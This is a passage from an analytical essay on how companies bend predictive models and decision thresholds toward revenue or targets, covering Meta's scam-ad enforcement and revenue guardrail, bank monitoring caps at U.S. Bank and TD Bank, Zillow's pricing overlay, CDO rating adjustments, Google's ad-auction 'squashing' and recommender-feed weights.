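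Regulators can change the calculation by raising m, as Taiwan did in 2024. It required Meta to verify all advertisers' identities and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and the company complied. It had decided against verifying advertisers everywhere, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue lost by blocking advertisers. Some of the ads blocked in Taiwan ran in other countries instead. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now came from advertisers it considered verified.

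### The revenue guardrail

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million of the $90 billion Meta took in during that period. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious," and added that the team had "specific revenue guardrails". Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection document and was not a hard limit.

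A revenue guardrail is a constraint and works quite differently from an estimate of costs. Suppose a platform earns 100,000 in six months and lets its fraud team's bans reduce that revenue by up to 0.15%, or 150. It has three groups of 100 advertisers, with fraud scores of 97%, 90% and 80%, and each advertiser would spend 1. The team can ban everyone in the 97% group and half of the 90% group before it reaches the limit.

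Now suppose scams become more common and the 97% group grows to 200. The team uses up its allowance before it has banned all of them, so every advertiser with a score of 90% stays. The threshold has risen because there is more fraud, although the cost of each kind of mistake hasn't changed. Under the cost formula, the threshold would have stayed the same and the team would have banned more advertisers.

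The guardrail also makes the team value revenue inconsistently. The team can give up a dollar to prevent a trivial scam while it is within the limit, but once it reaches the limit, it cannot give up another dollar even to prevent a ruinous one. A manager could avoid this by giving revenue a stated value in the decision rule, as the lender did with growth, and letting the total revenue given up vary.

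According to the manager's note, the limit covered revenue from both scam ads and "benign" ones that Meta blocked by mistake. Counting benign ads makes sense because wrongful bans harm honest businesses, but the limit measures Meta's lost revenue rather than the harm to those businesses. It also counts lost scam revenue in the same way, so blocking $1 million of fake investment ads uses as much of the limit as blocking $1 million of ads from florists. A more accurate model would use less of the limit on legitimate ads, but even a perfect one could block only $135 million of scam ads, or about 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning every six months from the legally riskiest ones.

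That comparison overstates how tight the limit was if Meta counted only net losses, because another advertiser's ad usually replaces a blocked one. Meta's other plans also suggest that the limit was not absolute. Its executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. A team that could lose only 0.15% of revenue could hardly achieve that drop of 2.8 percentage points unless other ads replaced nearly all the lost income or other teams made most of the cuts. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to provide it.

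Reuters does not report that Meta derived the 95% threshold from the revenue guardrail, and the two may have separate origins. But a team that is allowed to lose only a little revenue has a reason to keep its threshold high.

### Strikes and protected accounts

Meta also counts violations, and it allows larger advertisers more of them. According to a 2024 document, Meta's systems or staff had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Other documents show that some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

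Part of this gap could be reasonable. An advertiser with 100,000 ads and 500 strikes has broken the rules in 0.5% of its ads, while one with 20 ads and eight strikes has broken them in 40%. But a rule based on the violation rate would account for this without considering how much the advertiser spends. Rob Leathern, a former Meta executive, proposed something similar for advertising agencies in an interview for *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). He said Meta could drop any agency whose violation rate stayed above a set level. Size alone doesn't justify more lenience either. Banning a large advertiser by mistake costs more, but a large scammer also reaches more victims, so both sides of the cost ratio grow.

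Some accounts were also protected from automatic removal. Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies. When its systems flagged an ad from one of them, the ad stayed up until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen if the reviewers were busy. Meta called this "mistake prevention". It prevents mistaken removals, but a shortage of reviewers then has the same effect as approving the ad. According to one document, the delay was long enough for scammers "to accomplish their objectives".

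### The China enforcement team

Meta earned $18.4 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, and calculated that about 19% of its China revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. In the second half of that year, a special enforcement team reduced the share to 9%. According to a late 2024 document, Meta asked the team to pause its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

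Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not order it to disband. According to Lazarus, Stone described the pivot as an instruction to "redouble efforts" against fraud globally, not just in specific markets. He also said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months.

Meta changed its treatment of new agencies at about the same time as it ended the team, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rebound came from each change. But the violating share fell when enforcement increased and rose after it stopped, which is good evidence that Meta could have kept the share lower. At 2024 revenue levels, the ten-point reduction corresponds to about $1.8 billion of ads a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue. That is more than seven times the later guardrail, before subtracting revenue from any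 ads that would have replaced them.

Revenue also affected individual enforcement decisions. In May 2025, Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in the previous month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the large agencies that controlled the accounts, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month and checked beforehand that colleagues working on ad growth would not object. Meta said these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

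### Lawsuits against Meta in 2026

In December 2025, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice announced a suit against Meta that included claims about scam ads (*V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*). Stone said Meta strongly disagreed with the allegations. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026. Santa Clara County in California followed in May, alleging that Meta "knowingly facilitates and profits from billions of scam advertisements", according to an announcement by the county's outside lawyers, BLB&G (*Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role*, 2026).

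Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state objects in particular to the penalty bids, alleging that Meta charged some suspected fraudsters more instead of blocking them. Rhode Island wants civil penalties, refunds for consumers, the return of Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. The complaint draws on the Reuters stories, so it does not independently confirm them. The suit could still lead to better evidence if the court orders Meta to hand over the original documents.

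Meta has done well in some of the private cases. By June 2026 a federal judge in California had dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI tools helped fraudulent investment schemes. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that federal securities law barred the claims, so the ruling did not depend on whether Meta's thresholds were reasonable. In another proposed class action, two financial professionals alleged that scammers had impersonated them in ads. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling".

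A third case, brought by Facebook users who lost money to fake ads, was before the federal appeals court for the western states in September 2026. The users argue that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). Meta answers that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Both statements could be true, since a company may be able to catch much more fraud than it does without having promised to.

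### U.S. Bank's alert caps

The evidence about banks is firmer because regulators and prosecutors obtained the banks' internal records. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. Monitoring software generates alerts about unusual activity, and investigators review the alerts and decide which to report.

At U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, managers set the number of alerts to suit the number of investigators. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted as accurate. One part of the bank's system scored each transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the system to produce a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert for every score above a certain risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004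 to 500 by 2009, while the bank grew. Another part of the system used 22 rules to look for suspicious patterns, and the bank capped the alerts from the six rules that produced the most. The bank said it cut the scored alerts because the rules were better at finding suspicious activity, but that doesn't explain why it also capped alerts from the rules.

The bank knew it was missing cases that should have been reported, because its staff regularly investigated a sample of those just below the cut-off. In 2009, 17 of 47 such cases (36%, though the internal memo gives 26%) led to a report. By November 2011, the share that led to a report ranged from 30% to 80% across the four rules tested. The average was 50%, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

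These rates imply a cost ratio, as Meta's 95% does. An investigation costs the same whatever it finds, so it is worthwhile if the chance of finding something reportable, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the investigation. By not investigating cases with a 50% chance of being reportable, the bank acted as though a missed report cost it less than two investigations.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but did not have enough investigators. The bank had 32 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. That April it stopped the testing. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers in question would eventually cross the threshold anyway. But the analysis behind this claim used a small sample of customers, and fewer than half of them had crossed it.

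A new head of anti-money-laundering then ordered the bank to end the limit on scored alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds, chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month, as before. The number ranged from 380 to 610. Anyone who inspected the settings would have seen a score threshold, as in a system based on risk, with no way to tell that its value came from the old cap. Bank officials also hid the caps from their main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. One manager described the program as using "smoke and mirrors" to deceive the agency.

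The bank later reanalysed about six months of transactions without these restrictions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, covering $719 million of transactions. About one alert in eleven led to a report. This rate was far lower than in the earlier tests, as expected, because those tests covered only cases next to the cut-off, while the reanalysis went much further below it and added money transfers that the bank had not monitored. Any bank has to stop investigating somewhere, but it would be much easier to defend stopping where one case in eleven is reportable than where half are.

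The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* reports a $528 million penalty under an agreement that deferred prosecution for two years. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. In its filing, U.S. Bancorp (2018) called the compliance program involved a "legacy" program. By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

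### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank limited its monitoring through the budget. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets, including the one for preventing money laundering, were not supposed to rise from year to year. The bank admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* for its guilty plea in October 2024. It made no substantive update to its monitoring system between 2014 and 2022, although its business grew and regulators repeatedly warned it about the system.

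The main effect was that TD Bank's system did not examine domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most checks and many other types of transaction. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), 92% of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, but three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank, and FinCEN found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions.

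Testing cases just below the threshold, as U.S. Bank did, would not have found this problem at TD Bank, because the system gave no score to transactions it never examined. TD Bank would have had to sample the unmonitored transactions. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion and to accept an independent monitor for three years.

### Bank of America's claim filter

Bank of America's filter had the opposite problem and treated too many honest people as fraudsters. During the pandemic, states paid unemployment benefits onto the bank's prepaid cards, and many cardholders reported that someone had stolen their money. In July 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined the bank a total of $225 million. The Bureau found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter, which denied people's claims and froze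 their accounts. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings, and pointed to the unprecedented level of fraud against the unemployment programmes.

The regulators did not have to show that the bank chose the filter to save money, though a bank could easily have that motive. An automatic denial saves an investigator's time and, if the claim is genuine, the refund as well. An honest cardholder bears the cost of a wrongful denial. If a bank counts only its own costs, a is close to zero, and so is the cut-off, so the bank denies almost every claim. The fine and the compensation that the Bureau ordered for cardholders moved some of that cost back to the bank.

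## Offsets on the estimate: house prices, bond ratings and ad click rates

Meta and U.S. Bank left their models' scores alone and changed the threshold for acting on them, but other organisations have changed the estimates themselves. The property company Zillow added money to its valuations of houses, a credit rating agency went beyond its model's results for complex bonds, and Google raised the predicted click rates in its ad auctions. The evidence about Google comes from a judge's findings after a trial, and the evidence about bond ratings comes from a statistical study and a settlement. Most of the Zillow account comes from investors' allegations, which no court has tested.

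### From the Zestimate to an offer

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. It is best known for the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's current value, which it publishes for more than 100 million homes. In 2018 it also began buying, repairing and reselling homes through a service called Zillow Offers. Zillow's chief executive, Richard Barton, set a goal of 5,000 homes a month.

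The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), filed by investors who sued Zillow, describes how the company priced each home. Zillow usually started with the Zestimate. If the owner asked for an offer, pricing analysts corrected the figure for what they knew about the home. Other models estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The result was an estimate of the home's resale price, which Zillow used as its initial offer. It then sent an inspector, subtracted the cost of repairs and made a final offer.

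Zillow's decision rule was to offer what it thought the home would sell for, so the initial offer was both an estimate and a bid. In February 2021, Zillow made the Zestimate itself an opening cash offer on some homes. Anyone who wanted Zillow to buy more homes could make that happen by raising the estimate.

Zillow aimed for an average return within two percentage points of zero on each home it resold, and hoped to profit from large volumes and from related services such as mortgages. With so thin a margin, it would lose money on thousands of homes if its offers were a few percent too high, but owners would sell to someone else if the offers were a few percent too low.

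### A model that was too low and a target that was too high

In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow earned 5.49%, before interest, on the homes it sold, but it bought 1,856 homes, fewer than it had planned. Rapidly rising house prices probably explain both results, because homes sold for more than Zillow had expected when it bought them, and owners turned down offers that did not allow for the rise. According to the complaint, an unnamed former senior data scientist said managers concluded that they were "under-modeling" the growth in prices.

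Zillow thus had a good reason to raise its estimates, just as the surgeons had a good reason to lower the predictions of a risk model that overestimated deaths. It was also missing its purchase target and falling behind Opendoor, a larger competitor. According to The Wall Street Journal, a senior vice president told colleagues at a meeting that spring, "This is code red." What Zillow did next is hard to judge, mainly because an honest correction and a push to buy more houses would both have raised its offers.

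### Project Ketchup

The investors allege that Zillow responded with an initiative called Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor. Its main tool was an amount added automatically to the offer after the models and the analysts had finished. Staff called this amount the "gross pricing overlay" and called one part of it the Offer Calibration System.

The former employees' accounts broadly agree but differ on details. The data scientist dated the first overlay to about the end of May 2021 and said it raised offers by roughly 4% on average. He believed the total had reached a national average of 7% to 8% by July. The Wall Street Journal reported that one overlay could add "as much as 7%", which would be a maximum, not an average. The *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, which summarises the allegations without ruling on their truth, also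 describes increases of up to 7%.

A former acquisitions analyst remembered the additions starting earlier, in about March. They were around $10,000 at first. The largest he saw was $100,000, and in one case the system added $75,000, or more than 9%, to his own valuation of $800,000. He could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the addition. He said it applied to about 10% of offers at the beginning, nearly half by the summer and 90% by September.

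Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. The timing is consistent with the overlay contributing to this increase, since owners are more likely to accept a higher price. But the overlay does not explain all of it, because Zillow also launched a new version of the Zestimate in June and expected it to make about 30% more homes eligible for an immediate cash offer.

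The investors also describe a second way of raising offers, which was to lower the repair estimate. Zillow subtracted the cost of repairs from its final offer, so a lower estimate meant a higher price for the seller. Zillow allegedly planned fewer repairs and assumed that it would pay contractors as much as 20% less. On a $30,000 job, a 20% cut adds $6,000 to the offer. The European bank's loan officers did something similar when they entered smaller debts for a borrower, but at Zillow the company set the policy. One contractor told Business Insider that Zillow paid $1.35 a foot for painting when a competitor paid $2.25. Contractors began to refuse the work, and unrepaired homes piled up.

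### When the overlay would have been right

A simple example shows how much the size of the overlay affected Zillow's return. Suppose its models and analysts expect to resell a home for $400,000. The table gives the return, before fees, repairs and interest, if the home sells for 5% more than expected, roughly as in the first quarter, and if it sells for exactly the expected price.

| Overlay | Offer | Return if the home sells for $420,000 | Return if it sells for $400,000 |
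|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | +5.0% | 0% |
| 4% | $416,000 | +1.0% | −3.8% |
| 7.5% | $430,000 | −2.3% | −7.0% |

If the models were still 5% too low, an overlay of 4% would have been a sensible correction, because it would have brought Zillow's return back inside its target range of plus or minus 2%. An overlay of 7.5% would have been too large even in that case. If the models had caught up with the market, any overlay would have produced a loss.

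The models may well have caught up, at least partly. Zillow announced in June that the new Zestimate could "react more quickly to current market trends". If it did, and the overlay was still in place, Zillow was correcting the same error twice. The data scientist said that the overlay was widely known within the division and that managers discussed it at monthly planning meetings, so secrecy would not explain such a mistake.

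The table leaves out a selection effect. Some valuations are too high and others too low, and owners are more likely to accept the high ones. Even if its estimates were right on average, Zillow would tend to buy the homes it had overvalued. Adding a flat percentage to every offer makes this worse, because it gives the owners of those homes even more reason to sell.

### Correction or target

In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for the Supreme Court to hear the case, Zillow describes the overlays as manual adjustments to its pricing algorithms "to improve their accuracy". Some of the investors' evidence supports this. The acquisitions analyst believed the additions reflected where Zillow's machine learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days, but could not give a specific basis for that belief. When analysts complained that the amounts were too large, the team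 insisted the amounts were correct.

Other evidence points to the purchase target. A former renovations manager recalled a meeting at which a senior manager said Zillow was paying more to gain market share. When the data scientist asked whether the company was worried about overpaying, his superior answered that it had more appetite for risk. That is a reason to bid more than a home is worth, but it isn't evidence that the home is worth more.

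According to the data scientist, managers gave both reasons at a planning meeting in May or June. They said they would adjust offers "aggressively" to keep up with a hot market, and that they were willing to take more risk. This account is quite believable, because people who need to buy more homes will find it easy to accept evidence that homes are worth more, and they may not know which reason persuaded them.

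The data scientist said Project Ketchup unofficially ended in about August, when it became clear that Zillow would catch up with its annual goal, but he did not think the company removed the overlay. The acquisitions analyst said the additions continued until November. A company correcting a forecasting error would be expected to shrink the correction as the error shrank, and a company chasing a target could stop once it met the target. If the two employees are right, Zillow did neither, and nobody may have been responsible for deciding when the overlay should end.

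Zillow's spreadsheet already listed the analyst's valuation and the addition as separate numbers. The company could have split the addition into expected price growth and a premium it was willing to pay to buy more homes. On a $400,000 home, these might have been $16,000 and $14,000. Managers could have checked the growth figure against resale prices within months, and debated whether buying a home was worth the premium.

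Combining them also made Zillow's own measurements less reliable. The acquisitions analyst said the company judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations, and that large additions hurt his results. When he reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, he always found that they would have sold at his price. His conclusion should be treated with some caution, because he was defending his own work and looked only at homes that were slow to sell. Still, a company will have trouble telling how accurate its analysts are if it scores them on prices they did not set.

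### The losses and the delay before them

On 5 August 2021 Zillow reported a return of 5.76% on the homes it had sold in the second quarter. It also announced record purchases, which it attributed in part to "the progress we have made in strengthening our pricing models". On the data scientist's dates, few if any of the homes sold by the end of June could have been bought at prices that included the overlay. Investors therefore saw profits from homes bought at the old prices alongside the volume of purchases made at the new ones. A lender that loosens its cut-off also reports flattering results for a while, because they still reflect loans made under the old cut-off.

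That autumn, the investment bank KeyBanc found that Zillow had listed 66% of its homes for less than it had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and lay off a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million on homes it had yet to buy. These losses total up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 per home. Zillow was then trying to sell 7,000 homes for an average of about $400,000.

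Barton said the company expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it held. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that this was about the size of the alleged overlays. The match, which agrees with the bottom right-hand corner of the table, suggests that the overlay caused the loss but doesn't prove it, because a forecast that was 7% too high would have had the same effect without an overlay. Zillow blamed its forecasts, saying at the time that it could not predict prices accurately enough for the business to be safe. It also blamed a shortage of labour and materials for the backlog of repairs. Holding a home cost about $225 a day, according to Business Insider, so a three-month delay would cost around $20,000.

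If about half of the offers carried an overlay in the summer of 2021, Zillow could compare its losses on those homes with its losses on similar homes bought in the same city and month without one. A forecasting error would hurt both groups, so the difference between them would be a reasonable estimate of what the overlay cost, though an imperfect one, since the system may not have chosen the homes at random. No such comparison is public.

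### The lawsuit and its settlement

The investors sued Zillow, arguing that it had credited better models for purchases it had achieved by paying more. They did not claim that the overlay itself was illegal. Jaeger (2026), in *Brief in Opposition*, the lead investor's answer to Zillow's petition, stresses that Zillow closed the business because its pricing models could not forecast prices, only three months after telling investors that those models had improved.

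Zillow denied fraud. In the appeals it argued mainly about whether the investors could sue as a group. Its share price had fallen after the bad news of October and November, but Zillow argued that this news did not include its manual adjustments, or overlays, so the fall could not show what would have happened if the company had disclosed them earlier. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Memorandum* (2025), Zillow contended that it first revealed the overlays on 9 and 17 November, a week or more after it had announced the closure. On that account, Zillow did not tell investors about the overlays at any time while it was using them to buy homes.

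The appeals court rejected the argument and in September 2025 upheld the decision to let the investors sue together. It held that the later announcements had revealed enough about Zillow's pricing problems to bear on the company's earlier statements. The court refused a rehearing in January 2026, and Zillow petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in June. The Supreme Court's docket, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026), lists the petition as denied on 5 October.

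A little over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million. Stempel (2026) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing, that insurance will cover about $48 million and that a judge still has to approve the deal. Hagens Berman (2026), the investors' law firm, said it would ask the court for preliminary approval. Real Estate News (2026) had reported in August that the court had scheduled a trial. The settlement would replace that trial, so a jury would not hear from the people who set the overlay, and the allegations about its size and purpose would probably remain unproven.

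### Bond ratings and the size of the AAA slice

An error in a house's valuation usually shows up within months, when the house is resold. The top slice of a complex bond may take years to lose money, so an adjustment to its rating can go unnoticed for much longer.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks created large numbers of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many debts, such as corporate loans or mortgage bonds, and sells claims on the pool in slices. The lowest slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses money only after losses have used up every slice below it. A rating agency's model estimates how much the pool could lose in a severe downturn. If the model estimates that a $100 million pool could lose $35 million, the top $65 million can be rated AAA, the best rating, because the other $35 million would absorb those losses.

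Investors accept a low interest rate on AAA debt, so the bank that creates a CDO wants the AAA slice to be as large as possible. The bank also chooses and pays the rating agency. An agency with a target for market share therefore has a reason to allow $77 million of AAA debt when its model supports only $65 million. This shrinks the cushion from $35 million to $23 million for all the AAA investors, including those who would have held AAA debt anyway.

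John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the AAA slice that a leading agency had approved for each of 916 CDOs with the slice its main model implied. The agency had often adjusted the model's figure, usually to allow a larger AAA slice, and by roughly 12% of the deal on average. The adjustments grew over time, and features of the deals that might have justified a better rating did not explain them well.

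They did find that the deals with the smallest AAA slices according to the model received the largest adjustments, as we would expect if banks wanted slices of a standard size and the agency made up the difference. The agency's adjustments were mostly increases, which counts against the innocent explanation that analysts thought the model was noisy and reasonably pulled its extreme results towards the average. Analysts doing that would have reduced unusually large slices about as often as they enlarged small ones.

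Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which also counts against the innocent explanation. If the agency's analysts had known something favourable that the model had missed, these deals should have held up at least as well as others with the same rating. The crisis hurt nearly all CDOs, so downgrades alone would prove little, but it does not obviously explain why the most heavily adjusted deals did worse.

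### S&P and the updates to its model

An agency can get a similar result by delaying a correction to its model instead of adjusting the output. Suppose a new version gives a default risk of 10% where the old one gives 7%, and the agency's tests favour the new version. Keeping the old version for another year has the same effect as subtracting three percentage points from the better estimate. The delay is also much harder to notice, because the agency can truthfully say that it followed its model.

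The U.S. Department of Justice sued Standard & Poor's, one of the largest rating agencies, over something close to this in 2013, alleging that S&P had misled investors by promising ratings free of commercial influence while worrying about its market share. S&P settled in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, which the federal government shared with 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an accompanying statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended in part on how the updates would affect its business with the banks that issued the bonds.

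S&P had denied the charges and pointed out that the settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law. The acknowledgement is still stronger evidence of motive than anything in the Zillow case, because it comes from the company. It is weaker evidence of the effect, because it doesn't show how different the ratings would have been if S&P had made every decision about its model on technical grounds. A company can also have ordinary reasons to delay an update, such as needing to test it or avoiding two changes in a year.

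### How Google prices a search ad

Google's case differs because it can observe the behaviour it estimates almost at once. When someone types a search, Google runs an auction among advertisers for the space near the results. An advertiser pays only if the person clicks, so even a high bid earns Google nothing without a click. Google therefore needs to know how likely a click is.

In simplified form, Google multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate and puts the ad with the highest score on top. The winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have kept it in first place. Call the runner-up's bid b, its predicted click rate q₂ and the winner's rate q₁. The winner's price multiplied by q₁ has to match the runner-up's score, so the price is

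b × q₂ / q₁.

Suppose two advertisers each bid $2, and their ads have click rates of 10% and 5%. Multiplying bid by click rate gives scores of 0.20 and 0.10. The first advertiser wins and pays the second's score divided by its own click rate, which is 0.10 / 0.10, or $1.00. It gets a discount because people are twice as likely to click on its ad.

A setting called squashing reduces that discount by moving the other ads' predicted click rates towards the highest rate in the auction. The full formula did not become public at Google's antitrust trial, so the figures here are only an illustration. If Google moves the lower rate a fifth of the way up, from 5% to 6%, the runner-up's score becomes 0.12. The winner then pays $1.20, even though neither advertiser has changed its bid and people are no more likely to click on either ad.

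If s is the fraction of the gap that squashing closes, the price rises by

b × s × (1 − q₂ / q₁)

which here is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.20. The increase is largest when the winner's ad is much better than its rival's, so advertisers with unusually good ads pay most of the extra cost. If the two ads have the same click rate, squashing does nothing.

Squashing can also change the winner. If the second advertiser bids $3.50, its score without squashing is 0.175, and it loses to the first advertiser's 0.20. At a squashed rate of 6%, its score is 0.21, and it wins with an ad that people are half as likely to click. Google also earns less. It would have collected $1.75 a click from the first advertiser on 10% of showings, an average of 17.5 cents per showing. It now collects $3.33 a click from the second on 5% of showings, or about 16.7 cents per showing. Too much squashing therefore costs Google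 money, so it has a reason to look for the setting that earns the most.

One could defend squashing as a statistical correction, since Google may have little data on a new ad and moving an uncertain estimate towards the average is standard practice. Such a correction would lower the 10% as well as raise the 5%. If both rates moved a fifth of the way to their average of 7.5%, they would become 9.5% and 5.5%, and the price would be about $1.16. A purely statistical correction can thus raise the price almost as much as squashing does, so the price increase alone is weak evidence of the reason for the adjustment. Actual clicks are better evidence. If people click on ads with a squashed rate of 6% only 5% of the time, the adjustment has made the estimate worse.

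### The trial and the disclosure order

Squashing and similar settings, which Google's staff called "pricing knobs", came to light in the federal government's antitrust case over Google's search business. Jerry Dischler, who then ran Google's advertising products, testified in 2023 that the company had changed its auctions in ways that raised prices by about 5% for a typical advertiser, and perhaps by 10% for some searches. He also said that Google tended not to tell advertisers about such changes. Government lawyers questioned him about emails from 2019 in which he and his colleagues, at risk of missing their quarterly target, discussed how to find more advertising revenue before the quarter ended.

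In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He also found that Google had used the pricing knobs to raise the price of text ads, typically by 5% to 15% at a time, and that it could do so profitably because advertisers had no comparable alternative. Increases of that size are hard for an advertiser to detect because the price of a click already moves from day to day as competitors change their bids, and nobody outside Google can see which click rate the auction used.

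Google replied that its ads had improved. If a click is more likely to lead to a sale than it was five years ago, an advertiser may pay more per click and still get better value. This may explain some of the long-term increase in prices, but it is a poor explanation for increases caused by squashing, since the $1.20 in the example buys the same click as the $1.00 did. Mehta did not accept that better quality explained the increases.

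A company can raise prices for reasons other than revenue, as Meta claims to do with the penalty bids it charges suspected scammers. Google could have raised its prices openly, for example with a higher minimum bid or a published fee. Advertisers would then have known that the increase came from Google and not from a competitor, and could have decided whether to keep buying.

Mehta's September 2025 remedy goes some way in that direction. It requires Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by quietly adjusting them. Google appealed against the judgment in January 2026. Under the order, advertisers must still work out how the changes affect their own bills, and much depends on what counts as material. A company that raises prices by 2% five times will have raised them by more than 10% in total, but could argue that none of the increases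 was large enough to disclose.

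## Recommender feeds: weights on predicted behaviour

Google's ad auctions depend on predicting one action, a click. Social media companies predict many, including likes, comments, shares and viewing time, and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions. They usually build their business targets into the weights.

### From predictions to a ranking

When someone opens a feed, the system gathers candidate posts, and a model estimates how likely that person is to take each of several actions on each post. The system then ranks the posts by

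score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted chance of an action and each w is its weight.

Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A ranks first. If the weight on comments is raised to 5, B ranks first with 0.19 to A's 0.15. The order flips when the weight on comments is more than three times the weight on likes, because A's lead on likes (six percentage points) is three times B's lead on comments (two points). Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, since doubling both would double every score.

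Companies often choose weights by experiment, so a weight of 5 for comments doesn't necessarily mean that the company believes a comment is worth five likes. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen users a feed with new weights and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The figures below are invented.

| Weight on comments | Users who return the next day | Users who call their feed worthwhile |
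|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 52% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 60.4% | 45% |

A company that wants people to return will choose a weight of 5, and one that goes by the survey will choose 1, and neither has to judge what a comment is worth. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), platforms use A/B tests to find the ranking that best retains users and rarely have data on what users say they want.

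### YouTube's watch time

YouTube built its target, watch time, into the prediction itself. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people watched for longer over those that merely attracted clicks. Its managers set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016. That year the YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described how they trained a model to distinguish videos that people clicked on from videos they ignored, weighting each click by how long the person then watched.

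Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click and watch for five minutes each. Weighted by minutes watched, the clicks add up to 100, against 980 showings without a click, so the model learns odds of 100 / 980, or 0.102. The true average is 0.1 minutes of viewing per showing. As long as few people click, the model's odds are a good estimate of expected viewing time. The heavy weight on pneumonia cases in Caplin and colleagues' experiment made the model's estimate less accurate, whereas YouTube's weights make its model estimate viewing time instead of the odds of a click.

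The engineers had a good reason to rank by viewing time instead of clicks, because ranking by clicks promoted deceptive videos that people soon abandoned. Longer viewing also served the company's growth goal, so we can't tell from the change alone which reason mattered more.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

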